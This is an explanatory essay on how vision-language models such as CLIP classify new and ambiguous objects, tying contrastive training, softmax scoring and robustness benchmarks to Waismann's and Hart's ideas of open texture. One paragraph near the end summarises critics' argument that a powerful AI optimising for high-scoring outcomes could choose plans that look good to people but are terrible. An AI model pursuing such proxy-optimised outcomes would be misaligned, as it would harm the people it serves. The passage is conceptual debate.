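# Whether vision-language models can classify new and ambiguous things through words

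## How models match pictures to words, and what open texture means

A vision-language model is a computer model trained on images and text together, mostly pictures from the web with the captions people wrote for them. It learns to link how things look with what people call them, without anyone first sorting the pictures into categories. A user can show it a photograph of an object, offer the names "mug" and "bowl", and get back the better match.

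Earlier image classifiers chose from a fixed list of categories. They were usually tested on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose best-known version has 1,000 categories and 1.28 million training images. A classifier trained on that version could assign only those 1,000 categories, and to add another, its makers had to collect labelled pictures and train it again. A model that accepts any name seems to remove that restriction. But people also keep encountering things that their words don't clearly cover, and a model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures may handle these well or may just fail in different places. To judge the evidence, we need to know what such a model computes when it "classifies" something, and which of several different situations people mean when they call a case new or unclear.

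### How CLIP learns

The best-known design is the contrastive model, and the standard example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training). Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. To cover a wide range of concepts, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries. The queries included every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia and the entries of WordNet, a large dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. They took up to 20,000 pairs per query, which kept the most common words from dominating the dataset.

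CLIP has two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a caption into a vector with the same number of entries. CLIP scales both vectors to length one and measures how well they match by their cosine similarity, which is then the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. The similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

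During training the two encoders process a batch of $N$ pairs at a time ($N$ was 32,768), and the model computes the similarity $s_{ij}$ between every image $i$ and every text $j$ in the batch. Of these $N \times N$ numbers, $N$ belong to true pairs and the rest to mismatches. The training procedure adjusts both encoders so as to lower this loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\alpha s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{\alpha s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{\alpha s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{\alpha s_{ji}}}\right]$$

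The first term treats each image as a multiple-choice question with all the captions in the batch as options. The second does the same for each caption, with the images as options. The factor $\alpha$ multiplies the similarities before they are compared. CLIP learns $\alpha$ along with its other parameters, starting from about 14, and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100 because training became unstable above that.

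This loss falls when a picture's own caption lies closer to it than the other 32,767 captions in the batch do, whether or not that caption describes the picture correctly. CLIP therefore learns whatever helps it tell captions for mugs from captions for other things. It gets little training on where mugs end and bowls begin unless the captions distinguish the two often enough.

### From similarity to an answer

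Zero-shot classification, the use of such a model on a task for which it got no labelled examples, reuses the same machinery. The user writes each candidate name into a short sentence such as "A photo of a mug.", and the text encoder turns each sentence into a vector. The model compares the vector of the new image with each of these and converts the similarities into shares that add up to one, by a function called the softmax:

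$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{\alpha s_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{\alpha s_j}}$$

Here $x$ is the image, $s_k$ its similarity to the $k$-th name, and the sum runs over all the names on the list.

If a photograph has a similarity of 0.28 to "mug" and 0.26 to "bowl", the softmax without the stretching factor would split them 50.5% to 49.5%. With $\alpha$ at 100, the similarities become 28 and 26. The ratio between the shares is then $e^2$, or about 7.4 to 1, which gives "mug" 88% and "bowl" 12%. If a third name, "cup", is added with a similarity of 0.29, it gets about 71%, while "mug" drops to 26% and "bowl" to under 4%. The share for "mug" falls because the list of names changed, even though the photograph and its similarity to "mug" stayed the same.

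Only the differences between similarities affect the shares, so a photograph with similarities of 0.15 and 0.13 also gets 88% and 12%, even if it shows something neither name describes, such as a bicycle. The shares must add up to one over the names on the list, and there is no share for "none of these".

*Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) tested whether six classifiers, including CLIP, have low confidence in their answers when the correct name is missing from the list. Each classifier labeled the 50,000 ImageNet validation images twice, once with all 1,000 names on the list and once with the correct name removed, so every answer in the second run was wrong. Low confidence was a poor sign of a wrong answer. When the confidence threshold was set low enough to keep 95% of the correct answers from the first run, only about half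 of the answers that passed were correct. SigLIP scores each name separately, so it could in principle give all of them a low score, but it did no better than the other classifiers.

Lengthening the list, the obvious remedy, can make models less accurate. *Delving into the Openness of CLIP* (2022) points out that users can in theory extend CLIP's vocabulary as far as they like. But when Miller and colleagues added related WordNet nouns to the ImageNet list, accuracy fell, and so did the models' ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. They also added decoys, random strings such as "braxl", so that images of things off the list could be matched to those instead of to real names. With 2,500 decoys, one model, ImageBind, gave a wrong real name to 22,872 images instead of 50,000, but its ordinary accuracy dropped from 76.8% to 68.4% because it also matched some images of listed things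 to decoys.

CLIP's list of labels is open only in the sense that the user can write anything on it. Radford and colleagues describe the text encoder as a network that generates a classifier from the names it receives, and that seems right. Each list produces a new classifier, which is as closed as the old ImageNet classifiers.

### Models that answer in words

Generative multimodal models, the kind used in today's chat assistants, don't need the list. *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the typical design as an image encoder, a projector and a large language model. The image encoder turns a picture into a sequence of vectors. The projector converts each vector into the format that the language model uses for words, and the language model takes the converted vectors and the user's question as input and generates an answer.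 The early and widely copied version in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) used CLIP's image encoder and a single matrix as the projector.

The training goal also differs from CLIP's. In the setup *LatentLens* (2026) describes, the language model learns to predict each word of the caption from the image and the words before it. The loss is the sum of $-\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$ over the caption's words $y_t$. Radford and colleagues had first tried to train a captioning model like this from scratch, but gave it up because it learned to recognise ImageNet categories far more slowly than a contrastive model did. Starting from a pretrained language model avoids much of that problem.

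A generative model can answer "a handmade soup mug" or "I can't tell", which a softmax over two names cannot. This also makes its accuracy harder to measure, since someone must decide whether "soup mug" counts as "mug". In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) compared the usual ways of measuring it on five generative models, all older than the current leading systems. One method lets the model answer freely and assigns the answer to the category name with the nearest text vector, another puts all 1,000 names in the question, and a third offers four choices. The method changed the scores considerably, and not always in the same direction. On the original ImageNet labels, GPT-4o scored 70.9% with free answers and 75.4% with the full list, while LLaVA-OneVision scored 62.0% with free answers and only 43.4% with the list, partly because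 it gave names that were not on the list despite being instructed not to. Four-way multiple choice produced higher scores than either, which Kisel and colleagues consider too optimistic.

They also had people relabel 31,250 of the images. The annotators found that no ImageNet category fitted 4.3% of them, and that more than one fitted another 38%. When no category fits, Kisel and colleagues count every answer as correct, since there is nothing to check it against. This is reasonable for scoring a benchmark, but it means that these images, which matter most here, contribute nothing to the comparison. Free answers are also scored by their nearest category name, which turns them back into choices from a closed list.

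### Open texture

In all these cases, a correct name exists but is missing from the list. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann considered a more radical situation, in which there is no correct answer. Waismann, an Austrian member of the Vienna Circle who later taught at Oxford, called the feature of words that allows this "open texture". His German term was *Porosität der Begriffe*, the porosity of concepts. Ogleznev (2022) notes in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts* that William Kneale suggested the English phrase.

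Waismann's examples come from his 1945 paper "Verifiability", and Shapiro and Roberts (2019) quote them at length in *Open Texture and Analyticity*. In one, a man says that there is a cat next door, then strokes the animal and hears it purr. Later it grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. It is then unclear whether it was a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species. In another, a substance looks like gold and passes every chemical test for gold, but gives off a new kind of radiation. Waismann grants that such things do not happen, but he thinks the mere possibility shows that nobody ever finished defining "cat" or "gold". People define a word to distinguish a thing from similar things they know about, such as gold from other metals and alloys, but not from things they haven't considered.

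Shapiro and Roberts define a word as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts about the object determine whether the word applies. The condition about the facts excludes cases that closer inspection could settle. Inspecting the giant cat further would not help, because the observer in the story may already know everything about it and still have to decide whether to apply the word.

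The idea of open texture began as an argument against verificationism, the doctrine that ties a statement's meaning to how one would check it. On Ogleznev's account, Waismann argued that nobody can completely check a statement like "there is a cat next door" because nobody has completely defined its terms, and that nobody has done so because nobody can completely describe a material thing. Mathematical terms can be completely defined. A rule for generating the natural numbers settles what counts as a natural number, even though nobody can test a conjecture on all of them.

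Shapiro and Roberts take an everyday example of open texture, the word "mother", from Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy. The word was not vague, but it rested on the assumption that one woman fills all the roles of a mother. Then technology made it possible for one woman to supply the egg, another to carry the child and a third to raise it, and it became pointless to ask which of them was the real mother. Shapiro and Roberts say that a community can respond by ruling on the new cases one way or the other, letting the word split into several senses, or coining new terms like "gestational mother". Some words might resist this, as "gold" might if atomic number settles what gold is, but that depends on the arguments about whether words or data can close open texture.

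### Vagueness, ambiguity and plain error

Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Heap" and "pink" are vague, and he wrote that "Vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot." Shapiro and Roberts illustrate this with the word "tall". If borderline cases cause trouble, people can agree to call a man tall when he measures at least 1.835 metres, because they know the scale in advance and only have to choose a point on it. With the giant cat, nobody knew beforehand that a rule would be needed about size or coming back from the dead.

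His account of vagueness is weaker. He described a vague word as one whose use fluctuates and open texture as something like the possibility of vagueness, and *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* (2025) objects to both descriptions. Shapiro and Roberts see no need to decide whether one is a kind of the other. For work on models, it is safer to call a word vague when it lacks a sharp boundary along a known scale. A borderline case is one where competent speakers who see all the facts still disagree or hesitate. For example, drinking vessels vary in depth, and some are borderline between "cup" and "bowl".

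Ambiguity is a different problem, in which a word or picture has more than one reading, and each reading may be perfectly clear. Radford and colleagues found this in ImageNet, which has one category for construction cranes and another for the birds, both named "crane". In a dataset of pets, "boxer" is a breed of dog, but a text encoder given only that word could as easily place it near athletes. Context resolves this, and Radford and colleagues found that adding "a type of pet" to the sentence helped on the pet dataset. Pictures can be ambiguous too. One ImageNet photograph has the single label "sunglasses", but the annotators working for Kisel and colleagues also found a T-shirt and a bubble in it. All three objects are easy to identify, so the photograph has more than one correct label.

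A model can also make a plain error. Kisel and colleagues show a photograph of a suspension bridge that one strong model classed as a viaduct and another as a pier. Competent speakers would agree on what it shows, so both models were wrong. The difference between an error and a borderline case matters for scoring, because a model that hesitates over a borderline vessel may be doing what people do, yet it still loses points if the test accepts only one name.

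### Cups, bowls and graded categories

Psychologists and linguists began to measure unclear boundaries between categories in the 1970s. Misra and Rayz (2021), in *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing*, summarise the main results. Eleanor Rosch found that people treat membership in a category as a matter of degree. William Labov asked people to name drawings of vessels. They agreed on names for vessels of typical shape but disagreed a great deal about the ones in between, which were too tall for a bowl and too wide for a cup. Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg repeated their questions to the same people a few weeks later and found that many of their answers had changed on cases such as whether a tomato is a fruit.

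*Family Resemblances* (Rosch and Mervis, 1975) proposes that some members of a category seem better examples than others because they share more attributes with the rest of the category and fewer with other categories. The paper tests this idea in six experiments. When subjects listed the attributes of things that others had already rated for typicality, the ratings correlated closely with the number of shared attributes. This seems a little like what a contrastive model learns, since its loss also rewards placing an image close to its matching text and far from other texts, and likewise for each text and its matching image. The resemblance is only suggestive, and experiments are needed to show whether a model's similarities follow human judgments.

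Graded ratings don't necessarily mean that membership in a category is graded. *What some concepts might not be* repeated Rosch's rating task with exactly defined categories, such as "odd number", and people still gave graded answers. Every whole number is either odd or not, so a thing can be a poor example of a category and still belong to it completely. Softmax scores need even more caution. A score of 88% for "mug" doesn't measure how fully the object belongs to the category, since adding "cup" to the list of labels can lower it to 26%. It also isn't an estimate of how many people would say "mug", unless someone has checked it against people's answers. Labov's method, which records what share of speakers use each name for the same drawing, provides the kind of data needed for that check.

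### Four senses of "new"

The claim that a model recognises "new" categories may mean any of four things, and evidence about one often has little bearing on the others.

- The category may be outside the task's label list. The model may have seen thousands of examples, but the user left the name out. Miller and colleagues created this situation with ordinary ImageNet categories by deleting one name at a time. Putting the name back solves the problem.
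- The category may be rare in the training data, with only a handful of captioned pictures among hundreds of millions. Capping the common queries, as the makers of CLIP did, does nothing to produce more pictures of scarce things.
- The category may never have been paired with its name in training. Pictures of the thing may be there under captions like "our day at the zoo", and the word may be there in other captions, but no pair joins the two.
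- The category may not have existed when the model was trained. A product that came out the following year appears in neither the pictures nor the captions.

The term "zero-shot" has a narrow and a broad sense. In older computer vision research it meant recognising kinds of object that were absent from training. Radford and colleagues say they use it more broadly, for datasets that the model did not train on. Their headline result, 76.2% on ImageNet without using any of its labelled examples, is zero-shot only in the broad sense. ImageNet takes its categories from WordNet, and the queries used to gather CLIP's training pairs covered the WordNet entries, so the training data very probably included most of those categories by name, many times over. The result was still a large advance on the 11.5% of the previous zero-shot attempt, but it is not evidence about things that never appeared with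 their names in training.

None of the four senses is the same as open texture. A phone that goes on sale next month will be new to every existing model, but its maker will have named it and buyers will have no doubt that it is a phone. Waismann's cat is hard to classify even though "cat" must be among the most common words in any set of captions. An object can also be both new and hard to classify. Ogleznev considers how the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's famous rule "No vehicles in the park" applies to Segways and hoverboards. A model trained before the Segway existed could not have learned its name. A few captioned pictures would fix that, but they would not settle whether a Segway is a vehicle, for the model or for a person.

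## Arguments over whether words or data can settle an unforeseen case

A vision-language model returns an answer even when nobody has decided the case, as with the Segway in the park. People disagree about whether more captions and pictures make such cases rarer. Some hold the reduction view, that these cases become steadily rarer. Others hold the relocation view, that closing each gap leaves another open nearby, so the hard cases change but don't become fewer.

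### Why language and data might reduce them

Radford and colleagues argued for training on captions because ordinary language can express a much wider range of visual concepts than a fixed list of labels. The same reasoning, applied to unforeseen cases, also supports the reduction view.

1. A case catches a classifier unprepared when neither its label list nor its training pictures cover it.
2. Words combine. Someone who knows "horse" and "stripes" can describe a zebra before seeing one.
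3. A model that has learned how such words relate to the look of things can compare the description with a picture, and so recognise some things that nobody photographed for it.
4. Each new batch of captioned pictures covers combinations that earlier batches left out.
5. So as vocabulary and data grow, a smaller and smaller share of cases will catch the model unprepared.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. A model may have learned what horses and stripes look like and still fail to combine them, and only experiments can show whether it succeeds. The fourth premise is weaker than it looks because people mostly upload more pictures of the same things. A dataset ten times as large may contain ten times as many ordinary mugs but hardly any new kinds of vessel. The conclusion is also modest, since it concerns only how often a model meets an unforeseen case and allows for some remaining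 however much data there is.

### Why definitions leave gaps

The giant cat and the radiating gold illustrate the first premise of Waismann's argument.

1. People limit an empirical word only in the directions that they have had reason to think about.
2. A definition consists of further words, and most of these have the same kind of gaps.
3. A definition is no more exact than the least exact word in it.
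4. So any definition of an empirical word leaves some possible cases undecided.

Waismann applied the third premise to his own work. Shapiro and Roberts quote him defining "analytic" in terms of "logical truth" and certain operations on sentences, then conceding that any blur in those terms makes "analytic" equally blurred. Ogleznev cites a more everyday case from Brian Bix about the park rule. If a vehicle is defined as a mechanical device that transports people or cargo, makes noise and pollutes the air, the definition excludes bicycles, but it also lets a quiet electric car into the park. Ogleznev also quotes the philosopher J. L. Austin, who imagined a goldfinch that explodes or quotes Virginia Woolf. Austin thinks we would not then admit to having been wrong about the goldfinch, but would simply not know what to say.

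This argument doesn't yet apply to a model that learned from pictures, because such a model has no definitions. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* similarly objects that Waismann seems to think only definitions draw boundaries. Most people learned the word "mug" from seeing mugs. But the argument extends to examples through Wittgenstein's remark that "every course of action can be made out to accord with the rule," which *Metis AI* (2026) quotes in a discussion of norms that AI systems may have to apply. A million photographs of mugs with handles are consistent both with a rule that a mug must have a handle and with a rule that mugs usually have one. On Wittgenstein's view, as *Metis AI* presents it, a community's continuing practice fixes what a rule requires in a new case. A trained network produces some output for any image, but if the people who wrote the captions never faced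 the case, nothing in their captions makes that output correct.

Waismann argues that an undecided case could always arise, but such cases might turn up only once in a billion pictures, so someone who accepts his whole argument can also accept the reduction argument. The relocation argument needs a further premise about how fast new cases arrive. Hart (1958) supplies one in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, where he says that human invention and natural processes keep producing variants on familiar things. Whether they do so faster than data catches up is an empirical question.

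### What counts as a book

Recent labelling work shows on a small scale what happens when people try to settle the cases a word leaves unclear. In *Beyond Saying Less*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to stop a generative model from mentioning objects that are not in the picture. They needed to know which of 160 named objects appeared in each of 5,000 photographs, so they had another model, Qwen3.6-27B, judge all 800,000 combinations. Where a general instruction gave unreliable results for a name, they blamed vague boundaries and wrote special instructions for that name. The one for "book" defines it as "a visible physical book-family reading, writing, or bound document object".

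The written rules settle some disputes over what counts as a book. An e-reader showing a novel is not a book, nor is a picture of a book on a poster. Spines on a shelf count if the judging model can recognise at least one, but a row of coloured rectangles does not. An open book counts even if only its pages and central binding show. Some rulings depart from ordinary speech. For example, a menu normally doesn't count unless it is clearly a booklet or brochure, so a stapled menu is a book, although few people would call it one.

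The new wording also raises disputes that the plain word "book" did not. It is unclear whether a ring binder full of lecture notes counts as a bound document. The instruction excludes loose sheets but does not cover pages that have come out of their binding and still lie between the covers. A hollow book for hiding jewellery has a cover and a spine but no pages, and an e-reader in a leather case can look exactly like a closed book. "Book-family" does not help with any of these, since one has to know what a book is to know what belongs to its family. A longer instruction could settle some of these cases, but its wording would have unclear cases of its own.

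Long and colleagues also wrote a joint instruction for "chair" and "bench", because separate judgments on the two had been inconsistent. The instruction clearly separates a chair, which seats one person, from a bench, which seats several. But it counts a stool as a chair unless the stool serves only as a table or a plant stand, so a stool used as a plant stand changes category when someone takes the plant off it. The original difficulty was about shape, and the instruction relocated it to use.

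How often such cases matter is less clear. For each name, Long and colleagues drew 30 photographs at random, checked the recorded judgments by hand, and revised the instruction until a fresh draw contained no errors. This test is lenient, because if 5% of the judgments for a name are wrong, a draw of 30 will still contain no errors about one time in five. Also, 76 of the 160 names apply to fewer than 100 of the 5,000 photographs, so a typical draw for one of these would include at most one picture of the object, and would be even less likely to include a borderline one.

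Training on the labels still raised the share of objects a model mentioned in AMBER, a separate test, from 64.0% to 73.2%, with about the same rate of invented objects. Training on the photographs' older and sparser labels raised it only to 66.1%. The new labels had sharper definitions and also covered more kinds of object, and this comparison does not separate the two effects. The result does fit Shapiro and Roberts's concession that people can make a term precise enough for the purpose at hand even though open texture may remain.

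### Whether there is an answer to find

Waismann assumed that in his strange cases no answer exists until people supply one. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam gave a reason to doubt this for natural kinds, such as chemical elements and biological species. On their view, people mean the word "gold" to refer to whatever shares the underlying nature of the usual samples, even if they don't know what that nature is. If that nature is having 79 protons, then Waismann's radiating metal either was gold all along or never was, and a chemist can find out which.

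Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the metaphysics behind this view, but they see limits to it. Words for artefacts, such as "chair" and "table", seem open-textured. Different sciences also divide things differently, and everyday purposes call for other divisions. A cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a biologist has better reason to group them with oranges. A further problem for a model is that a thing's hidden nature may not show in a photograph. Gold and a good imitation can look identical, and a billion more pictures of shiny metal won't teach the model to tell them apart. Captions by people who had tested the metal would help, so on this view a certain kind of data can settle some of the hard cases. Such data wouldn't help with mugs and bowls, which have no hidden nature.

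Epistemicists hold that even vague words have sharp boundaries. According to Timothy Williamson, the best-known epistemicist, there is an exact depth at which a vessel stops being a bowl, and the way people use the word fixes it. Nobody can know that depth, because a slightly different pattern of use would have changed it without any speaker noticing. An epistemicist could likewise say that the giant cat either is or isn't a cat, and that we don't know which. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* faults Waismann for failing to separate semantic points from epistemic ones, and the distinction matters here. It matters less for testing models, because the people who write captions and answer keys don't know where the boundary is either, so a model could classify a borderline case correctly only by luck. An experiment on models would give the same results whether the boundary is unknowable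 or does not exist.

Hart argues that when a rule's words don't settle a case, someone has to decide it. In the park rule, "vehicle" has a core of settled meaning, which includes cars, and a penumbra of debatable cases, such as roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. The facts about a toy car don't determine whether it is a vehicle for the purpose of the rule, so whoever classifies it must make a decision that is "not dictated to him" by those facts. The decision need not be arbitrary, because a judge can have good reasons for it, drawn from some idea of what the law ought to be, even though they do not amount to a proof.

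Lon Fuller replied that even in core cases, whether a rule applies depends on its purpose. Frederick Schauer retells his counterexample, in which patriots want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is clearly a vehicle, yet it seems odd to think that the rule forbids the memorial. If Fuller is right, a model could label every truck correctly and still misapply the rule.

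Thornton (2023) argues in *Closing In on Open Texture* that Hart and Waismann described different phenomena, and that Hart's is closer to ordinary vagueness in law. Their examples seem to support this. Hart could list roller skates because they already existed, and a town council could settle the matter by adding a line to the rule, but nobody could have listed Waismann's cat. Many difficult pictures are like Hart's roller skates, because someone could have ruled on them in advance but had no reason to.

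A model that classifies a doubtful object gives an answer without anyone having made the sort of decision that Hart describes. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) discuss this problem for language models in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*. They point out that courts and medical bodies also settle unclear terms, but usually with traceable reasoning and named authors whom others can challenge. They warn that a model may force borderline cases into crisp labels, which hides the fact that the cases were borderline. The instruction for "book" has this effect, because it tells the judging model to mark a doubtful object as absent, and the finished table records only present or absent. A model trained on the table then loses a point for a clause that mentions the object. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models must often choose one reading to be useful. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure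 how often the practice does harm.

Veronica Cibotaru interprets open texture through prototype theory, which grew out of Rosch's experiments on graded categories. If people build a concept around a prototype and apply it flexibly to other things, the concept doesn't settle every case in advance, and experience may bring cases that challenge its familiar use. The same flexibility lets people describe new kinds of experience with old words. This account fits Hart's roller skates well, but it fits the giant cat less well, since the giant cat resembles ordinary cats in almost everything except size. A model that worked purely by similarity might call it a cat without showing doubt, whereas Waismann expects people to hesitate.

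A similar dispute has arisen over human values. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) collects objections to the argument that superhuman AI threatens human survival. One is that AI systems might learn human values from examples, as image generators learned what human faces look like. The generators learned this well enough to produce convincing new faces, and far more easily than some earlier writers on AI risk had expected. Critics reply that people recognise faces almost perfectly but are much worse at recognising a good future, so some plans in the training data could look wonderful to them and be terrible. They add that a powerful system searching for the highest-scoring outcome may end up far from any example that people have judged. Success with faces is evidence only about the range of cases that the examples cover. The critics' reply resembles the argument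 against settling unforeseen cases with data, except that the critics think there is a right answer which people miss, while Waismann thinks there is no answer yet.

### What each view predicts

Both views expect models to improve with more data. They differ on what happens outside the region that the data covers.

| Kind of case | If unforeseen cases are becoming fewer | If they are only moving |
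|---|---|---|
| Categories that are rare in the training data | Errors fall as captioned pictures accumulate | Errors fall, for the same reason |
| Things that no caption pairs with their name | Errors fall even without such pairs, because descriptions stand in for them | Errors remain until pairs arrive |
| Familiar things with strange parts or in strange settings | The gap to ordinary pictures narrows as models grow | The gap persists, or closes on well-known tests and reopens on new ones |
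| Things whose name divides competent speakers | The model's answers divide in similar proportions | The model answers with confidence, or hesitates over different things |

Falling errors on rare categories therefore support neither view, although they are the easiest kind of progress to demonstrate. The second and third rows are more informative, but a fall in errors there supports reduction only if the training data did not include the test pictures or pictures very similar to them. Otherwise the model may have been trained on the unforeseen case in the meantime.

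Ordinary accuracy tests can't show what happens in the last row, because they give a model a lower score for reflecting people's disagreement over a borderline case. Suppose that 60% of speakers call a certain vessel a cup and 40% call it a bowl, and that we score a model against one speaker picked at random. A model that always answers "cup" will agree with that speaker 60% of the time, while a model that gives the two answers in the same proportions as people do will agree only 52% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$).

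The loss used to train generative models behaves differently. If such a model gives "cup" a probability $p$ and "bowl" the rest, its average loss on captions written by these speakers is

$$-0.6\log p - 0.4\log(1-p)$$

The average loss is lowest at $p = 0.6$, at about 0.67, and rises to about 1.85 at $p = 0.99$. So training on the words of many people pushes a model to be less certain where those people disagree, which is a good argument for reduction. But it applies only where the data contains enough captions of such vessels by different people, and a new kind of object has none.

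This helps contrastive models less. Their loss is lowest when similarities reflect how much more likely a caption is with this picture than with pictures in general, which cancels the advantage of common names. Even an ideally trained contrastive model would therefore split its answer between "cup" and "bowl" differently from speakers, unless the two words were equally common in captions. A model of either design may also split its answer 60 to 40 because the photograph is dark or blurred, so a fair comparison needs pictures in which people can see the vessel clearly and still disagree about its name.

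## Comparisons of trained models on changed test images

The easiest way to look for unforeseen cases is to test existing models on pictures that differ from the usual ones, such as sketches, photos taken from odd angles, or animals far from their normal surroundings. The reduction view predicts that larger models will lose less accuracy on such pictures, while the relocation view predicts that new tests will keep exposing new gaps.

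### Effective robustness

Raw scores on changed pictures can mislead, because a model that is better at everything will be better at these too. Rohan Taori and colleagues proposed a correction in 2020, which Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, explain and then criticise. If one plots many classifiers by their accuracy on a standard test and their accuracy on a shifted one, the points usually fall near a straight line, provided that both axes use the logit scale:

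$$\mathrm{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

This scale stretches the two ends, so that an improvement from 98% to 99% counts for more than one from 50% to 51%. A regression finds the slope $w$ and the intercept $b$ of the line, which gives a predicted shifted accuracy for any standard accuracy $x$:

$$\tilde\beta(x) = \mathrm{expit}\left(w\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + b\right)$$

Here expit turns a logit back into an accuracy. A model's effective robustness is its actual shifted accuracy minus this prediction.

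Suppose $w = 1$ and $b = -1$. Model A scores 80% on the standard test, which is 1.39 on the logit scale. Subtracting 1 gives 0.39, so the line predicts an accuracy of 59.5% on the shifted pictures. If model A scores 59.5% on them, its effective robustness is zero. Model B scores 70% on the standard test, so the line predicts 46.2%. If model B scores 60% on the shifted pictures, its effective robustness is 13.8 points, although its accuracy there is only half a point higher than model A's.

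### CLIP's result in 2021

CLIP's developers compared their best zero-shot model with ResNet-101, a conventional classifier trained on ImageNet's labelled pictures. Both score 76.2% on ImageNet, so the line predicts the same shifted accuracy for both. The ResNet-101 scores below come from *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024). The video scores are averages of two scoring methods.

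| Test set | Pictures | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, gathered much as the originals were | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ObjectNet | Objects in varied poses and settings | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that fooled an earlier classifier | 2.7% | 77.2% |
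| ImageNet-Vid | Video frames | 62.8% | 92.3% |
| Youtube-BB | Video frames | 53.1% | 91.9% |

"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision" reports that zero-shot CLIP models shrank the gap between accuracy on ordinary and shifted test images by up to 75%. The gap was measured using only the ImageNet categories that each shifted set contains, so the figure can't be calculated from this table.

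The size of CLIP's lead depends partly on how the tests were built. ImageNet-A is the extreme case. According to *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026), its makers kept a photograph only if ResNet-50 models misclassified it and gave the right answer less than 15% confidence. ResNet-101 is closely related to those models, so its 2.7% accuracy is largely a result of this selection, which did not involve CLIP.

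The two video sets use broader categories than ImageNet does. To find a person, ResNet-101 has to pool its scores for "baseball player", "bridegroom" and "scuba diver", whereas a CLIP user can write "person". Writing a new list of names for each dataset raised CLIP's average effective robustness by 5 points, mostly through large gains on a few datasets. This is a benefit of the link to language, but it comes from better names and has little to do with recognising altered pictures.

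CLIP's developers also fitted a classifier to its image vectors using ImageNet's labelled training images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted test sets fell slightly, and most of the effective robustness disappeared. They had no confident explanation, and finding one requires controlled training experiments.

CLIP may also have had some of the test pictures in its training data. Its makers searched for duplicates across 35 datasets and found a median overlap of 2.2%, which rarely changed a score by more than 0.1 points. Wang, Jia and colleagues were not convinced, and removed test pictures that resembled those in YFCC100M, a public collection that partly overlaps CLIP's training data. Accuracy then fell on ImageNetV2 and rose on Stylized ImageNet, a set of artificially restyled pictures, and they concluded that overlap explains at least part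 of CLIP's robustness. But they used one of CLIP's own image encoders to judge resemblance. CLIP's makers had tried that early on and given it up, because the encoder treated different pictures of the same kind of thing, such as two soccer balls, as near-copies. Removing such pictures could take out the most typical examples, which would lower accuracy even without any duplicates. ObjectNet can't contain copies, because its pictures appeared after CLIP's makers had collected their data, and CLIP's lead there is about 40 points.

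### A baseline that allows for different training data

The more serious objection is that which models lie above the line can depend on the choice of standard test. Shi and colleagues trained CLIP-style models on 15 million captioned pictures from YFCC and compared them with models trained on ImageNet. When they used ImageNet accuracy to predict accuracy on ImageNetV2, the YFCC models mostly lay above the line for the ImageNet models, as earlier work had found. They then made a second standard test from YFCC pictures kept out of training, using the captions to assign ImageNet category names. When they used accuracy on this test to make the predictions instead, the ImageNet models came out ahead.

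So each group looked robust when the standard test came from the other group's kind of data. A model does worse on pictures unlike the ones it learned from, which lowers its standard accuracy, and the line then predicts too little for it on the shifted test. Shi and colleagues therefore predicted shifted accuracy from both standard tests at once:

$$\beta(x, y) = \mathrm{expit}\left(w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b\right)$$

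Here $x$ is accuracy on ImageNet and $y$ is accuracy on the test made from captioned pictures. Suppose model A learned from ImageNet and model B from captions, both weights are 0.5, and $b$ is −0.5. Model A scores 80% on ImageNet and 60% on the captioned test. Model B scores 70% and 72%. The formula predicts 59.8% for both on the shifted pictures, and model B's advantage of 13.8 points shrinks to 0.2.

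The same thing happened with the real models. Across ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, the average effective robustness of the 13 YFCC models fell from 2.59 points to 0.77. For 14 models trained on LAION, a larger public collection of captioned web pictures, it fell from 5.96 points to zero. Adding a second predictor always improves the fit somewhat, but this improvement was far too large to be explained by that alone. On ImageNet-R, the share of the variation among 107 models that the formula explained ($R^2$) rose from 22% to 98%.

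The method requires knowing each model's training data, so it can't be applied directly to the original CLIP, whose 400 million image-text pairs are private. Shi and colleagues tested larger public copies of CLIP trained on LAION. With the method, the copies' average effective robustness fell from 22.59 points to 1.30, but 7.49 points remained on ImageNet-R.

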